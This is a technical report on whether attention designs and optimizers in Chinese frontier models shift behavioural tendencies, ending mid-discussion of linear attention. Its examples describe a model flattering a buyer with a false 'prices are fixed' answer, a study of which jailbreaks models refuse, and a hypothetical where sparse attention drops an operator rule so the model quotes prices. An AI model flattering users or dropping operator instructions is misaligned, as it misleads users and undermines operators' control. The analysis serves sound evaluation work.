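# Architecture and Optimizer Choices in Chinese Frontier Models and Their Effect on Model Behavior

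## The question, and the parts of a language model it concerns

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, hold what it has learned. Developers choose the text the model learns from (the data) and the score that training tries to improve (the objective). They also choose an architecture, the fixed pattern of computations that uses the weights, and an optimizer, the rule for adjusting the weights during training. Chinese laboratories have published some unusual architectures and optimizers. DeepSeek has compressed the mechanism through which a model reads earlier text and, in later models, limited it to selected parts of that text. MiniMax and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, have built models that replace much of this mechanism with a running summary of fixed size.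 Several laboratories divide their models into hundreds of small sub-networks, and some train with Muon, a newer optimizer.

These architecture and optimizer choices make models cheaper to train or run, but it is less clear whether they also change how models behave. If two laboratories used the same data and objectives but different architectures or optimizers, would their models behave differently?

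The question matters in practice because people who worry about one model's faults often add a second model from another company, for example to check the first one's code or to vote on an answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) takes from ecology the point that such redundancy helps only where the parts respond differently to the same disturbance. A reviewing model that flatters the user in the same cases as the model that wrote the code will approve the mistake. Differences in engineering therefore protect users only if they change behavior.

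Models seem to be more alike than their labels suggest. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened about 60 percent of the time, compared with one third for random picking. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, the average was 42 percent against a chance level of about 13, and pairs with the same base architecture agreed about 7.6 percentage points more than others. This difference is only weak evidence for an effect of architecture, because many models on such leaderboards descend from a few released base models, so those with the same architecture often share weights and data too. Kim and colleagues also found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even across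 different architectures and companies.

### From text to weights

A model handles text as tokens, short pieces such as a common word or a fragment of a rare one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The next-token training loss measures how badly those predictions fit real text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. A token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. Pretraining lowers this loss over a very large body of text, typically trillions of tokens for a frontier model. In post-training, developers train the pretrained model further on examples of good answers, then reward it for answers that human raters or automatic checks prefer. The model's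 refusal habits, its tone and much else that users take for its character form during post-training, building on what it learned in pretraining.

Most current models are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain two main parts. The first is attention, through which a token takes in information from earlier tokens. For every token the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query $q_t$ of the current token meets the key $k_i$ of each token up to and including itself, and the match between them decides how much of the value $v_i$ flows in:

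$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

The number $d$ is the length of the query and key lists, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. The fraction on the right is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. Because it uses exponentials, a token with a clearly higher score can take nearly the whole share, which is how a model can retrieve a single name from many pages back. A layer runs many of these computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values.

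While a model writes, the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with every token. A model with 60 layers and 64 heads of width 128 would store 2 × 60 × 64 × 128 numbers per token, close to a million. At two bytes each, a text of 100,000 tokens would fill almost 200 gigabytes, more than most single chips can hold. The computation per token also grows, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. State-space models and other recurrent designs avoid both kinds of growth. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that a state-space model compresses the past into a recurrent state, whereas a transformer keeps past tokens for direct access.

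The other main part of a layer is the feed-forward layer. For each token separately, it multiplies the token's list of numbers by a large matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. These matrices contain a large share of a transformer's weights. Designs with many small sub-networks split up this part of the layer.

Training changes all the weights together. After each batch of text, the software computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. The optimizer uses the gradient to calculate the change to the weights. The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size. AdamW, the standard optimizer for years, rescales each weight's step using that weight's own gradient history. Muon computes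 the update for a whole matrix of weights at once and makes that update about equally strong in all directions.

Chance also affects the model that training produces. A single number, the seed, sets the weights' random starting values and the order of the training text. Two runs with different seeds but the same data, architecture and optimizer produce different models, and the size of that difference matters a good deal for the question.

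### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Behavior here means a model's propensities, because two models of unequal skill will always behave differently in some sense. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. It lists 28 propensities, including risk aversion, agreeableness and the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. A propensity, also called a disposition, is a stable tendency to give certain responses out of those the model is able to give. A model's tendency to refuse, flatter or deceive is a propensity in this sense.

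Suppose a buyer gives a language model a 300-page contract and asks whether prices are fixed. A sentence on page 212 lets the supplier raise them without notice. One model says prices are fixed because it never found the sentence, and it would also fail if asked to copy out the clause on price changes, so it lacks a capability. Another model can copy out the clause correctly, but when the buyer mentions that he hopes to sign today, it gives him the welcome answer that prices are fixed. If it regularly gives welcome answers when it could give true ones, it has a disposition to do so.

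Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. A standard model from educational testing gives the chance of success on a task as $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the ability of the test taker, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the sharpness of the transition between failure and success, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can do as much damage as too little, so they multiply two such curves:

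$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when $\theta$ is between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. The factor $A$ rescales the curve so that it peaks at 1. One of their examples offers a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50 percent chance of 30 dollars and a 1 percent chance of 500 dollars. The 30-dollar gamble has the highest average payoff, 15 dollars, but a chooser can miss it by being too reckless and trying for the 500 dollars, or too timid and taking the 10.

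In practice the two are harder to separate than the formulas suggest. Suppose a company tells a model at the start of a long session never to quote prices, and eighty pages later the model quotes one. The model may have disregarded the instruction or failed to retrieve it, and both look the same from outside. This is the most awkward case for the designs at issue here, because several of them change how a model reads distant text. A tester can repeat the instruction just before the question, and if the lapse disappears, that suggests the problem was recall. Asking the model to recite the instruction is a weaker check, because a model may retrieve a rule when asked for it but fail to retrieve it while answering something else.

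Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that existing tests of propensities often fail to separate them from capabilities when the test situations vary in difficulty. They keep the tasks easy so that ability never limits the result. This works well for comparing most models, but less well for comparing attention designs, which are least likely to behave differently on short, easy prompts.

### Two expectations

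Many people who train models expect the data and the objective to determine a model's behavior, and the design to affect only how efficiently it learns that behavior. An engineer then at OpenAI, jbetker (2023), stated this view bluntly in the blog post *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. According to the post, with enough weights and training time, nearly every model trained on the same dataset ends up at the same point, and neither architecture nor optimizer determines its behavior. The post is based on the engineer's experience and gives no measurements, and its concrete examples are image generators.

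The view has a good theoretical basis. All these models are trained to minimize the same loss, which reaches its minimum only when a model reproduces the true probabilities of the text. Two models at that minimum would assign the same probabilities to any passage of the kind they trained on, even if their internal computations differed. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that as models grow and train on more varied data, their internal representations converge too, across architectures and even across text and images.

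The available measurements support this, though they are limited. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) plots loss on general text against loss on test questions for more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during training). Each type of model followed a smooth curve. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve far more than replacing a transformer (Llama) with a state-space model (Mamba), which hardly moved it. Two of the models, each with about 420 million weights, had average test losses of 3.88 (Mamba) and 4.04 (Llama) when trained on the same educational web text. When the training data was a version of the Pile, the losses were 4.70 and 4.68. Changing the data therefore raised the loss by 0.82 for Mamba and 0.64 for Llama, while changing the architecture made a difference of 0.16 with the web text and 0.02 with the Pile.

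This may not prove much about disposition, because loss on the right answers to test questions is closer to a measure of capability. The evidence on optimizers is also limited. The study compared only AdamW and its close relative Adam, and its analysis left out most of the Adam runs because they failed to converge. Mayilvahanan and colleagues treat whether similar curves imply similar behavior as an open question.

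The rival expectation starts from the fact that real models never see all possible text. Many different settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well, so something besides fit to the data must determine which one training produces. Similarly, x + y = 10 has endless solutions, and the one you get depends on how you look for it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained sets of models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying little more than the random seed, and then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to show how a model generalizes. Models that scored about equally on standard evaluations performed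 differently on the stress tests.

If the random seed can affect which solution training reaches, so can the architecture and the optimizer, but they would favor some solutions systematically rather than at random. This preference is called an inductive bias. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that optimizers have such a bias, and *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that models with practically equal pretraining loss performed differently on later tasks.

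Studies of the networks' internals also support this view. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) tested whether models could recall an item that had appeared earlier with a cue. It found that attention models mostly learned a lookup known as induction, while most state-space models retrieved the item directly. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes two algorithms that transformers learn for tracking a changing situation. It found that which one a model learned depended much more on architecture and starting weights than on size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models, another family of transformers, tended toward one algorithm if they were pretrained and toward the other if they were not.

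Still, two different mechanisms can produce the same answers, and on those tasks they often do. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that equally good models can differ in theory, but that standard training often fails to produce this diversity unless someone intervenes. The disagreement is mainly about how models behave on prompts unlike their training data. The training loss leaves models little room to differ when a prompt resembles text they have seen many times. It leaves more room when a request is strange or two instructions conflict, and dispositions often show in these cases.

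### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence comes from controlled comparisons, in which someone trains two or more models that differ only in the part under study. Comparing released models will not settle the question, because DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models differ in data, post-training and much else besides architecture. Even in a controlled comparison, an architecture that learns faster will have a lower loss after the same amount of text, and the resulting difference in capability can confound a comparison of dispositions. It therefore helps to compare models at equal loss as well as at equal data. Post-training must also match, because it could otherwise create the differences under study.

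The comparison must also measure a disposition, such as how often a model flatters users or refuses requests. Most controlled comparisons report loss and benchmark accuracy, and two models can tie on both but differ widely in these behaviors.

Finally, the difference has to be larger than the difference between models trained with different seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine further copies of each of five small models, from 14 to 410 million weights, changing only the seed. Average accuracy hardly changed, but copies of the same model agreed only moderately on individual questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Scores for gender bias, which come closer to a disposition, varied widely between copies, though van der Wal and colleagues suspect that unreliable tests explain more of this than real differences do.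 In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured refusal directly. The pattern of which prompts a model refused correlated at 0.984 between copies from one pretraining run, at 0.811 between runs with different seeds and at 0.779 between runs on different data. How often a model refused depended more on the data than on the seed.

If a design's refusal rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, two runs of that design will differ by 4 points or more about a third of the time. A 4-point gap between one run of a model with standard attention and one run of a model with linear attention would therefore be almost no evidence that the attention type affects refusals. Averaging over several seeds makes comparisons more reliable. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), scores for cognitive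 biases varied somewhat across three fine-tuning seeds, but averaging them revealed stable patterns.

Runs that differ only in seed also help with a problem that *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) raises about all claims that models are too similar. Whether two models agree more than they should depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and there is no neutral figure for that. Two runs of the same design provide a concrete baseline. If models of different designs agree with each other as closely as these runs do, the test has detected no effect of design. The baseline has to come from models of similar size to those being compared. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models converged again late in training, while those of smaller models never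 did. Measurements on small models may therefore overstate the variation between seeds in large ones, and at the scale of a commercial model each additional seed costs as much as the original run.

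## Latent and sparse attention in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek has reduced the memory and computation needed for long texts over successive models. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version of each token. DeepSeek-V3.2 also limits how many earlier tokens each new token attends to, and DeepSeek-V4 merges neighboring tokens before storing them. The later changes seem more likely to affect behavior, because they can prevent the model from using part of the text.

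### Multi-head latent attention

In standard attention, a layer stores a separate key and value for every head. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one short list of numbers per token, the latent vector, from which each head can compute its own key and value. If $h_t$ is the state of token $t$ as it enters the layer, then:

$$c_t = W^{D} h_t, \qquad k_{t,i} = W^{K}_i c_t, \qquad v_{t,i} = W^{V}_i c_t, \qquad k^{R}_t = \mathrm{RoPE}(W^{R} h_t)$$

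The matrix $W^D$ shrinks the state to the latent vector $c_t$. The matrices $W^K_i$ and $W^V_i$ expand it into the key and value for head $i$. The last formula produces a small extra key that records the token's position. RoPE, short for rotary positional embedding, rotates pairs of numbers by angles that depend on the position, so that the match between a query and a key reflects how far apart their tokens are. All heads share this positional key, and each head appends it to its own key. The query has a matching extra part, and the softmax works as usual.

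The cache holds only $c_t$ and $k^R_t$. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 128 heads of width 128, a latent vector of 512 numbers and a positional key of 64. Standard attention with these heads would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token and layer. MLA stores 576, about 57 times fewer. With V3's 61 layers and two bytes per number, the cache for a text of 100,000 tokens takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 400.

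Rebuilding the keys and values of 100,000 tokens for every new token would waste much of this gain. Fortunately, the order of multiplication can change:

$$q_i^{\top}\,(W^{K}_i c) = (W^{K\top}_i q_i)^{\top} c$$

The software can transform the one new query and compare it directly with the stored latent vectors, instead of expanding every vector into a key. For values, it can add up the latent vectors first and expand only the sum. *LIMINAL* (2025), an analysis of how fast hardware can generate text, describes this merging of the key and value matrices with the query and output matrices. The merging works because the matrices are the same at every position. A rotation that varied with position would interfere with it, so a separate small key encodes position.

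Under MLA every token can still attend to every earlier token, but the model may lose detail because each token's state of 7,168 numbers is compressed into a latent vector of 512. The loss seems small in practice. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes MLA's performance as comparable to that of standard attention. V3 also did well at all lengths up to 128,000 tokens on a test in which the model must find a sentence hidden in a long text. Both findings concern capability, and MLA's inductive bias could still shift the model's dispositions. Only a comparison of two models trained on the same data, one with MLA and one without, would show this.

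### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

MLA makes the stored entries smaller without reducing their number. After 100,000 tokens, each head still compares its query with 100,000 entries. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek introduced in V3.2, puts a cheap filter in front of this step. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) calls the filter a lightning indexer. It gives each earlier token $s$ a score for the current token $t$:

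$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(q^{I}_{t,j}\cdot k^{I}_{s}\right)$$

The indexer is a simplified form of attention with its own small queries $q^I$ and keys $k^I$. Each of its few heads $j$ compares the current token's query with an earlier token's key, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The weights $w$, which depend on the current token, set how much each head contributes to the earlier token's score. The layer then runs MLA on only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At V3.2's maximum length of 128K (131,072) tokens, MLA attends to one token in 64.

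The indexer still scores every earlier token, so the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, but each score takes little computation. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that processing at a context of 128,000 tokens costs $0.30 per million tokens, down from $2.30 for the previous model.

DeepSeek trained V3.2 from a base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus, the last model in that series with full attention. First it froze everything except the indexer and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to predict the existing attention pattern. The target was the attention each earlier token received, summed across all heads and rescaled so that the totals added up to one. Then DeepSeek switched on token selection and trained all the weights on a further 943.7 billion tokens. In this stage the main model learned from the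 usual next-token loss, but the indexer learned only from the attention pattern, so it got no training signal about whether its selections helped the prediction.

### A near-controlled comparison

The first model with this design was V3.2-Exp, an experimental release from September 2025. Comparing it with V3.1-Terminus is the closest thing to a controlled comparison among DeepSeek's large models. In its technical documentation for V3.2, DeepSeek (2026) lists sparse attention as the only architectural change. DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp on additional text with the same distribution as the text it had used to extend V3.1-Terminus to long contexts, and it used the same post-training strategy for both models. On the V3.2-Exp model card, DeepSeek explains that it deliberately aligned the training configurations to measure the effect of sparse attention.

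V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp are still not perfectly matched. V3.2-Exp received almost 946 billion tokens of training that V3.1-Terminus did not, equal to about 6 percent of V3's original pretraining. A stricter experiment would have given V3.1-Terminus the same number of extra tokens with full attention. The post-training text may also differ, even though the post-training strategy was identical. DeepSeek's procedure is to train specialist models for mathematics, programming and other fields from the new base model, then use their answers to train the final one. If it trained new specialists for V3.2-Exp, the two models learned partly from different answers. There is also only one model of each kind, so it is unknown how much two runs of the same design would differ.

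DeepSeek published these scores for the pair:

| Test | What it covers | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge, multiple choice | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 80.7 | 79.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 74.9 | 74.1 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 88.4 | 89.3 |
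| HMMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Competitive programming | 2046 | 2121 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing | 76.1 | 74.5 |
| BrowseComp | Web research | 38.5 | 40.1 |
| BrowseComp-zh | Web research in Chinese | 45.0 | 47.9 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| SWE Verified | Fixing software bugs | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Fixing bugs in several programming languages | 57.8 | 57.9 |
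| Terminal-bench | Command-line tasks | 36.7 | 37.7 |

V3.2-Exp scored higher than V3.1-Terminus on seven tests and lower on six, with one tie. Most of the differences are small enough to be noise. AIME 2025, for example, has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, which is more than the gap between the models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* cites two outside evaluations on long texts. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, and did better on several measures of Fiction.liveBench, which uses long stories.

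All of this measures capability. The one result that touches on disposition comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two unnamed models. On November 10, 2025, the two DeepSeek models had closely matching Elo scores, the ratings that the site computes from these votes. A model that refused twice as many requests would probably have lost votes, so very large changes in disposition are unlikely, but smaller ones are possible. Voters may dislike extra refusals and enjoy extra flattery, so a model with more of both could end up with the same rating. DeepSeek's comparison did not separately test refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or instruction following.

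V3.2-Exp had nearly all its pretraining under full attention before DeepSeek added the indexer, which was then trained to copy the existing attention pattern. A match between the two models therefore suggests that existing behavior survives a late change of attention. A model trained with sparse attention from early on might develop differently, and better measurements of this pair would not show whether it does.

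For comparison, a change in post-training alone can shift a disposition substantially. DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale has the same architecture as V3.2, but DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning data and penalized long answers less. Average output on GPQA-Diamond was about 7,000 tokens for V3.2 and 16,000 for Speciale, and on Codeforces it was 42,000 and 77,000. How long a model deliberates before it answers is a disposition in the sense used here, since both models can write short and long answers.

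### How selection could affect behavior

Sparse attention could most plausibly affect behavior when the indexer leaves out an instruction. In the earlier example, a company tells a model at the start of a session never to quote prices. The indexer selects every token until the context exceeds 2,048 tokens. After 100,000 tokens, it has to choose between the instruction and everything the user and the model have written since. If a customer then asks what a repair will cost, the indexer may give high scores to the price list on the previous page and low scores to the rule. If no layer selects the rule while the model writes its answer, the model may quote a price that it would have withheld under full attention.

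The chance that the indexer drops an instruction depends on how closely it copies the original attention. Each head's attention weights sum to 1, so the weights of 128 heads sum to 128. With an indexer that ranked tokens exactly by the total attention they received, a token could miss the top 2,048 only if at least 2,048 others received as much or more. Its own total would then be at most 128/2,049, or about 0.06, so no head could have given it more than about 6 percent of its attention. Such an indexer would therefore keep any instruction that even one head attended to strongly. The text most at risk is text that many heads each attend to slightly, which might include a general rule about tone or confidentiality.

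The real indexer only approximates this ranking, and part of its training makes some errors hard to correct. Once DeepSeek switched on the selection, the indexer's loss covered only the selected tokens, so it gave no direct signal when the indexer wrongly left a token out.

However, the model has many chances to pick up an instruction. Each layer makes its own selection for each token, and tokens soon after the instruction can carry its content to later tokens that attend to them. DeepSeek also kept sparse attention on during post-training, so if the model lost reward there because it missed an early instruction, training could adjust its weights to make such instructions easier to find. This helps only to the extent that the post-training tasks resemble real sessions in length and content.

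Tests of long-text comprehension may not reveal such a problem. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reduced V3.2's indexer by factors of 2 to 32 and measured the effect on three long-text tests. Scores barely changed for reductions up to a factor of 4. At a factor of 32, the model lost 2.7 points on LongBench, 8.6 on RULER and 29.8 on LongBench v2. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another's output, reduced the LongBench v2 loss to 5.2 points. The same fault in selection can therefore have little effect on one test score and greatly lower another. All three tests measure capability, and a model could pass them and still overlook a standing rule that nobody asks about.

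A missed instruction alone would be a failure of recall, and so of capability. But if the indexer regularly ranked one kind of text above another, such as a user's recent, specific requests above an operator's older, general rules, the misses would start to look like a disposition. The model would then follow the user over the operator more often in long sessions than in short ones, even though its learned preferences were the same in both.

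Anyone with the released weights could test whether token selection changes refusals. When the prompt and answer together stay under 2,048 tokens, V3.2-Exp attends to every token, so any difference in refusals between it and V3.1-Terminus would have to come from the extra training or from chance. The experimenter could then place the same requests at the end of long documents. If the models' refusals matched on the short prompts but differed on the long ones, token selection would be the most likely cause. The experimenter could also rerun the long prompts on V3.2-Exp with the number of selected tokens raised until none are left out. The weights would be identical, but some of the change might occur because the model wasn't trained in that setting. DeepSeek's published comparison includes no measurement of this kind.

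### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4 combines selection with compression along the text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion weights and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Both accept up to a million tokens, and most of their layers alternate between two forms of attention.

Compressed sparse attention merges every four tokens into one cache entry. An indexer like V3.2's then scores these entries, and the layer reads the 1,024 highest-scoring ones in V4-Pro or 512 in V4-Flash. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. In a million-token text, a compressed sparse layer of V4-Pro reads 1,024 of 250,000 entries, while a heavily compressed layer reads all of its roughly 7,800. Both kinds of layer also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

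To merge a block of tokens, a heavily compressed layer computes a weighted average:

$$\bar{c} = \sum_{j \in \text{block}} s_j \odot c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is a list of 512 numbers computed from token $j$, and $s_j$ is a list of 512 weights. The symbol $\odot$ means that each number is multiplied by its own weight. For each of the 512 places, the weights of the tokens in the block are positive and add up to one, so the merged entry can take one feature mostly from one token and another from its neighbor. Compressed sparse attention works the same way, except that each entry draws on eight tokens: its own four and the four before them. Every merged entry serves as both key and value for all heads. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, note that this sharing alone halves the memory.

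According to *DeepSeek-V4*, at a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of V3.2's computation per token and 10 percent of its KV cache. V4-Flash needs 10 percent of V3.2's computation and 7 percent of its cache. Some of the saving comes from lower-precision number formats.

V4 also changes the residual connections, the paths that carry a token's state past each layer. In an ordinary transformer, a layer adds its output to the state it received. V4 carries four parallel copies of the state and mixes them at every step:

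$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l)$$

The rows of $X_l$ are the four copies, $F_l$ is the layer, $A_l$ combines the copies into the layer's input, and $C_l$ distributes its output among them. If the mixing matrix $B_l$ amplified the state by only 10 percent at each of 61 steps, the state would grow by a factor of more than 300, and training could become unstable. DeepSeek therefore requires all entries of $B_l$ to be nonnegative and every row and column to sum to one. Such a matrix can mix the copies but cannot amplify them overall, and neither can any product of such matrices. The method, called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, makes training stable and has no obvious link to any particular disposition.

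Compression adds another way for an instruction to lose its effect. V3.2 either reads a distant token or skips it, but V4 stores distant tokens only in merged form, which the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes as the clear downside of its savings. The merging weights depend on the tokens and their place in the block, so the model determines what to keep before a later user's question arrives. In a heavily compressed layer, a 40-token rule shares a 512-number entry with up to 88 tokens of other text. The compressed sparse layers keep a much finer record, but the model reads the rule through them only if the indexer selects it. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) points out that an entry in V4's cache no longer belongs to a single token, so its validity depends on the stretch of text it was built from.

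Some evidence suggests that V4's default attention leaves room for improvement. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) tested a method in which the model states which parts of its context it needs, which limits what the indexer scans and what the heavily compressed layers read. With V4-Flash, accuracy across 15 task sources rose from 79.1 percent to 82.1 percent, and a variant of the method reached 84.9 percent. The improvement does not necessarily mean that the indexer had missed something, since stating what is relevant might help a model in other ways. The tasks measured whether answers were correct, not whether the model followed instructions differently.

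Comparing V3.2 with V4 cannot settle the matter, because DeepSeek changed too much at once. It trained V4 from scratch, on 32 trillion tokens for V4-Flash and 33 trillion for V4-Pro, more than twice the 14.8 trillion used for V3. The new corpus gave more weight to long documents, included more multilingual text and added examples of models acting as agents. DeepSeek also replaced AdamW with Muon for most of the weights. It replaced the ordinary feed-forward layers at the start of the network with sets of small sub-networks, called experts, like those in the later layers. The last stage of V3.2's post-training was a single round of reinforcement learning that covered reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. For V4, DeepSeek instead trained a single model to match the output probabilities of several specialist models.

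The base models' scores don't isolate the effect of attention. V4-Flash, which has fewer than half as many weights as V3.2, scored higher on LongBench-V2 (44.7 against 40.2) but lower on the programming test BigCodeBench (56.8 against 63.9). Either gap could come from the attention, the data, the optimizer or the size of the model. DeepSeek credits V4-Flash's gains to the combination of architecture, data quality and training improvements. If V4 turned out to refuse or flatter more often than V3.2, its new post-training would be another possible cause.

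Later models are unlikely to make the comparison easier. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model divided into an encoder and a decoder, with revised compressed sparse attention, a hierarchical indexer and simplified constrained residual connections. DeepSeek plans to scale up architecture, pretraining and post-training together.

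## Linear attention in MiniMax, Kimi and Qwen models

DeepSeek's designs compress, select or merge the entries that a model stores for earlier tokens, but the memory they need still grows with the text. A linear attention layer instead summarizes all earlier tokens in a matrix of fixed size, so the 100,000th token takes no more memory or computation than the tenth. The layer cannot look up an individual earlier token exactly, so labs keep some softmax layers alongside the linear ones. MiniMax adopted such a hybrid and then abandoned it. Moonshot and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, have continued to use hybrids.

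### A running matrix

In softmax attention, the exponential and the division by a total tie each token's share to the current query, so the software has to keep every key and value for later queries. Linear attention uses the plain match between query and key as the weight, which allows a rearrangement:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\, q_t = S_t\, q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

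The term $v_t k_t^{\top}$ is a table of the products of each number in the value and each number in the key. When token $t$ arrives, the layer adds this table to the running matrix $S$. To read from $S$, the layer multiplies it by a query. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a technical walkthrough of Moonshot's largest model, keys and values in its linear layers have 128 numbers each, so each head's matrix holds 16,384 numbers. A standard attention head of the same width stores 16,384 numbers after 64 tokens and about 1,560 times as many after 100,000 tokens.

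A head stores all its memories in one matrix, so they can interfere. Suppose it stores the value $v_1$ under the key (1, 0) and then $v_2$ under the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so reading with the second key returns $0.6\,v_1 + v_2$ instead of $v_2$. If the values were 10 and 20, the result would be 26 instead of 20.

Softmax attention can avoid this with longer queries. A query ten times longer raises the two scores from 0.6 and 1 to 6 and 10, and the softmax then gives $v_2$ about 98 percent of the weight. In linear attention, a longer query only scales up the whole mixture. The mixing vanishes when keys are at right angles to each other, but with 128 numbers per key there can be at most 128 such keys, so some must overlap from the 129th token on.

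### The delta rule

The delta rule reduces interference by erasing what the matrix already returns for a key before writing the new value:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The expression in parentheses is the difference between the value the matrix should return for this key and the value it returns now. The write strength $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of this difference the update corrects. The update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S k_t - v_t\rVert^2$, so a layer that uses it (a DeltaNet layer) in effect trains a small memory as it processes the text.

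In the example, take $\beta = 1$. Before the second write, the matrix returns $0.6\,v_1$ for the second key, so the layer adds $v_2 - 0.6\,v_1$ under that key. Reading with the second key now gives exactly $v_2$. Reading with the first key gives

$$v_1 + 0.6\,(v_2 - 0.6\,v_1) = 0.64\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$$

Without the delta rule, it would have given $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$. The delta rule makes recall of the newer memory exact but reduces the older one's weight by about a third.

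The delta rule suits information that changes. If a program sets x to 3 and later to 7, the model stores both values under nearly the same key. A plain running sum then returns about 10 for x, while the delta rule returns 7.

### Gates that fade old entries

The delta rule erases an old entry only when a similar key arrives, so outdated entries on other subjects would stay in the matrix indefinitely. Gated DeltaNet adds a gate $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token and uses to shrink the whole matrix:

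$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.99, about 37 percent of an entry remains after 100 tokens and almost nothing remains after 1,000. Keeping about 37 percent after 100,000 tokens would require an $\alpha$ of 0.99999.

One rate for the whole matrix is crude, since a head may need to keep a name for many pages while it drops the last comma at once. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), Moonshot's version, gives each of the 128 places in a key its own rate. The single number $\alpha_t$ becomes a diagonal matrix $D_t$ that holds the 128 rates:

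$$S_t = S_{t-1} D_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

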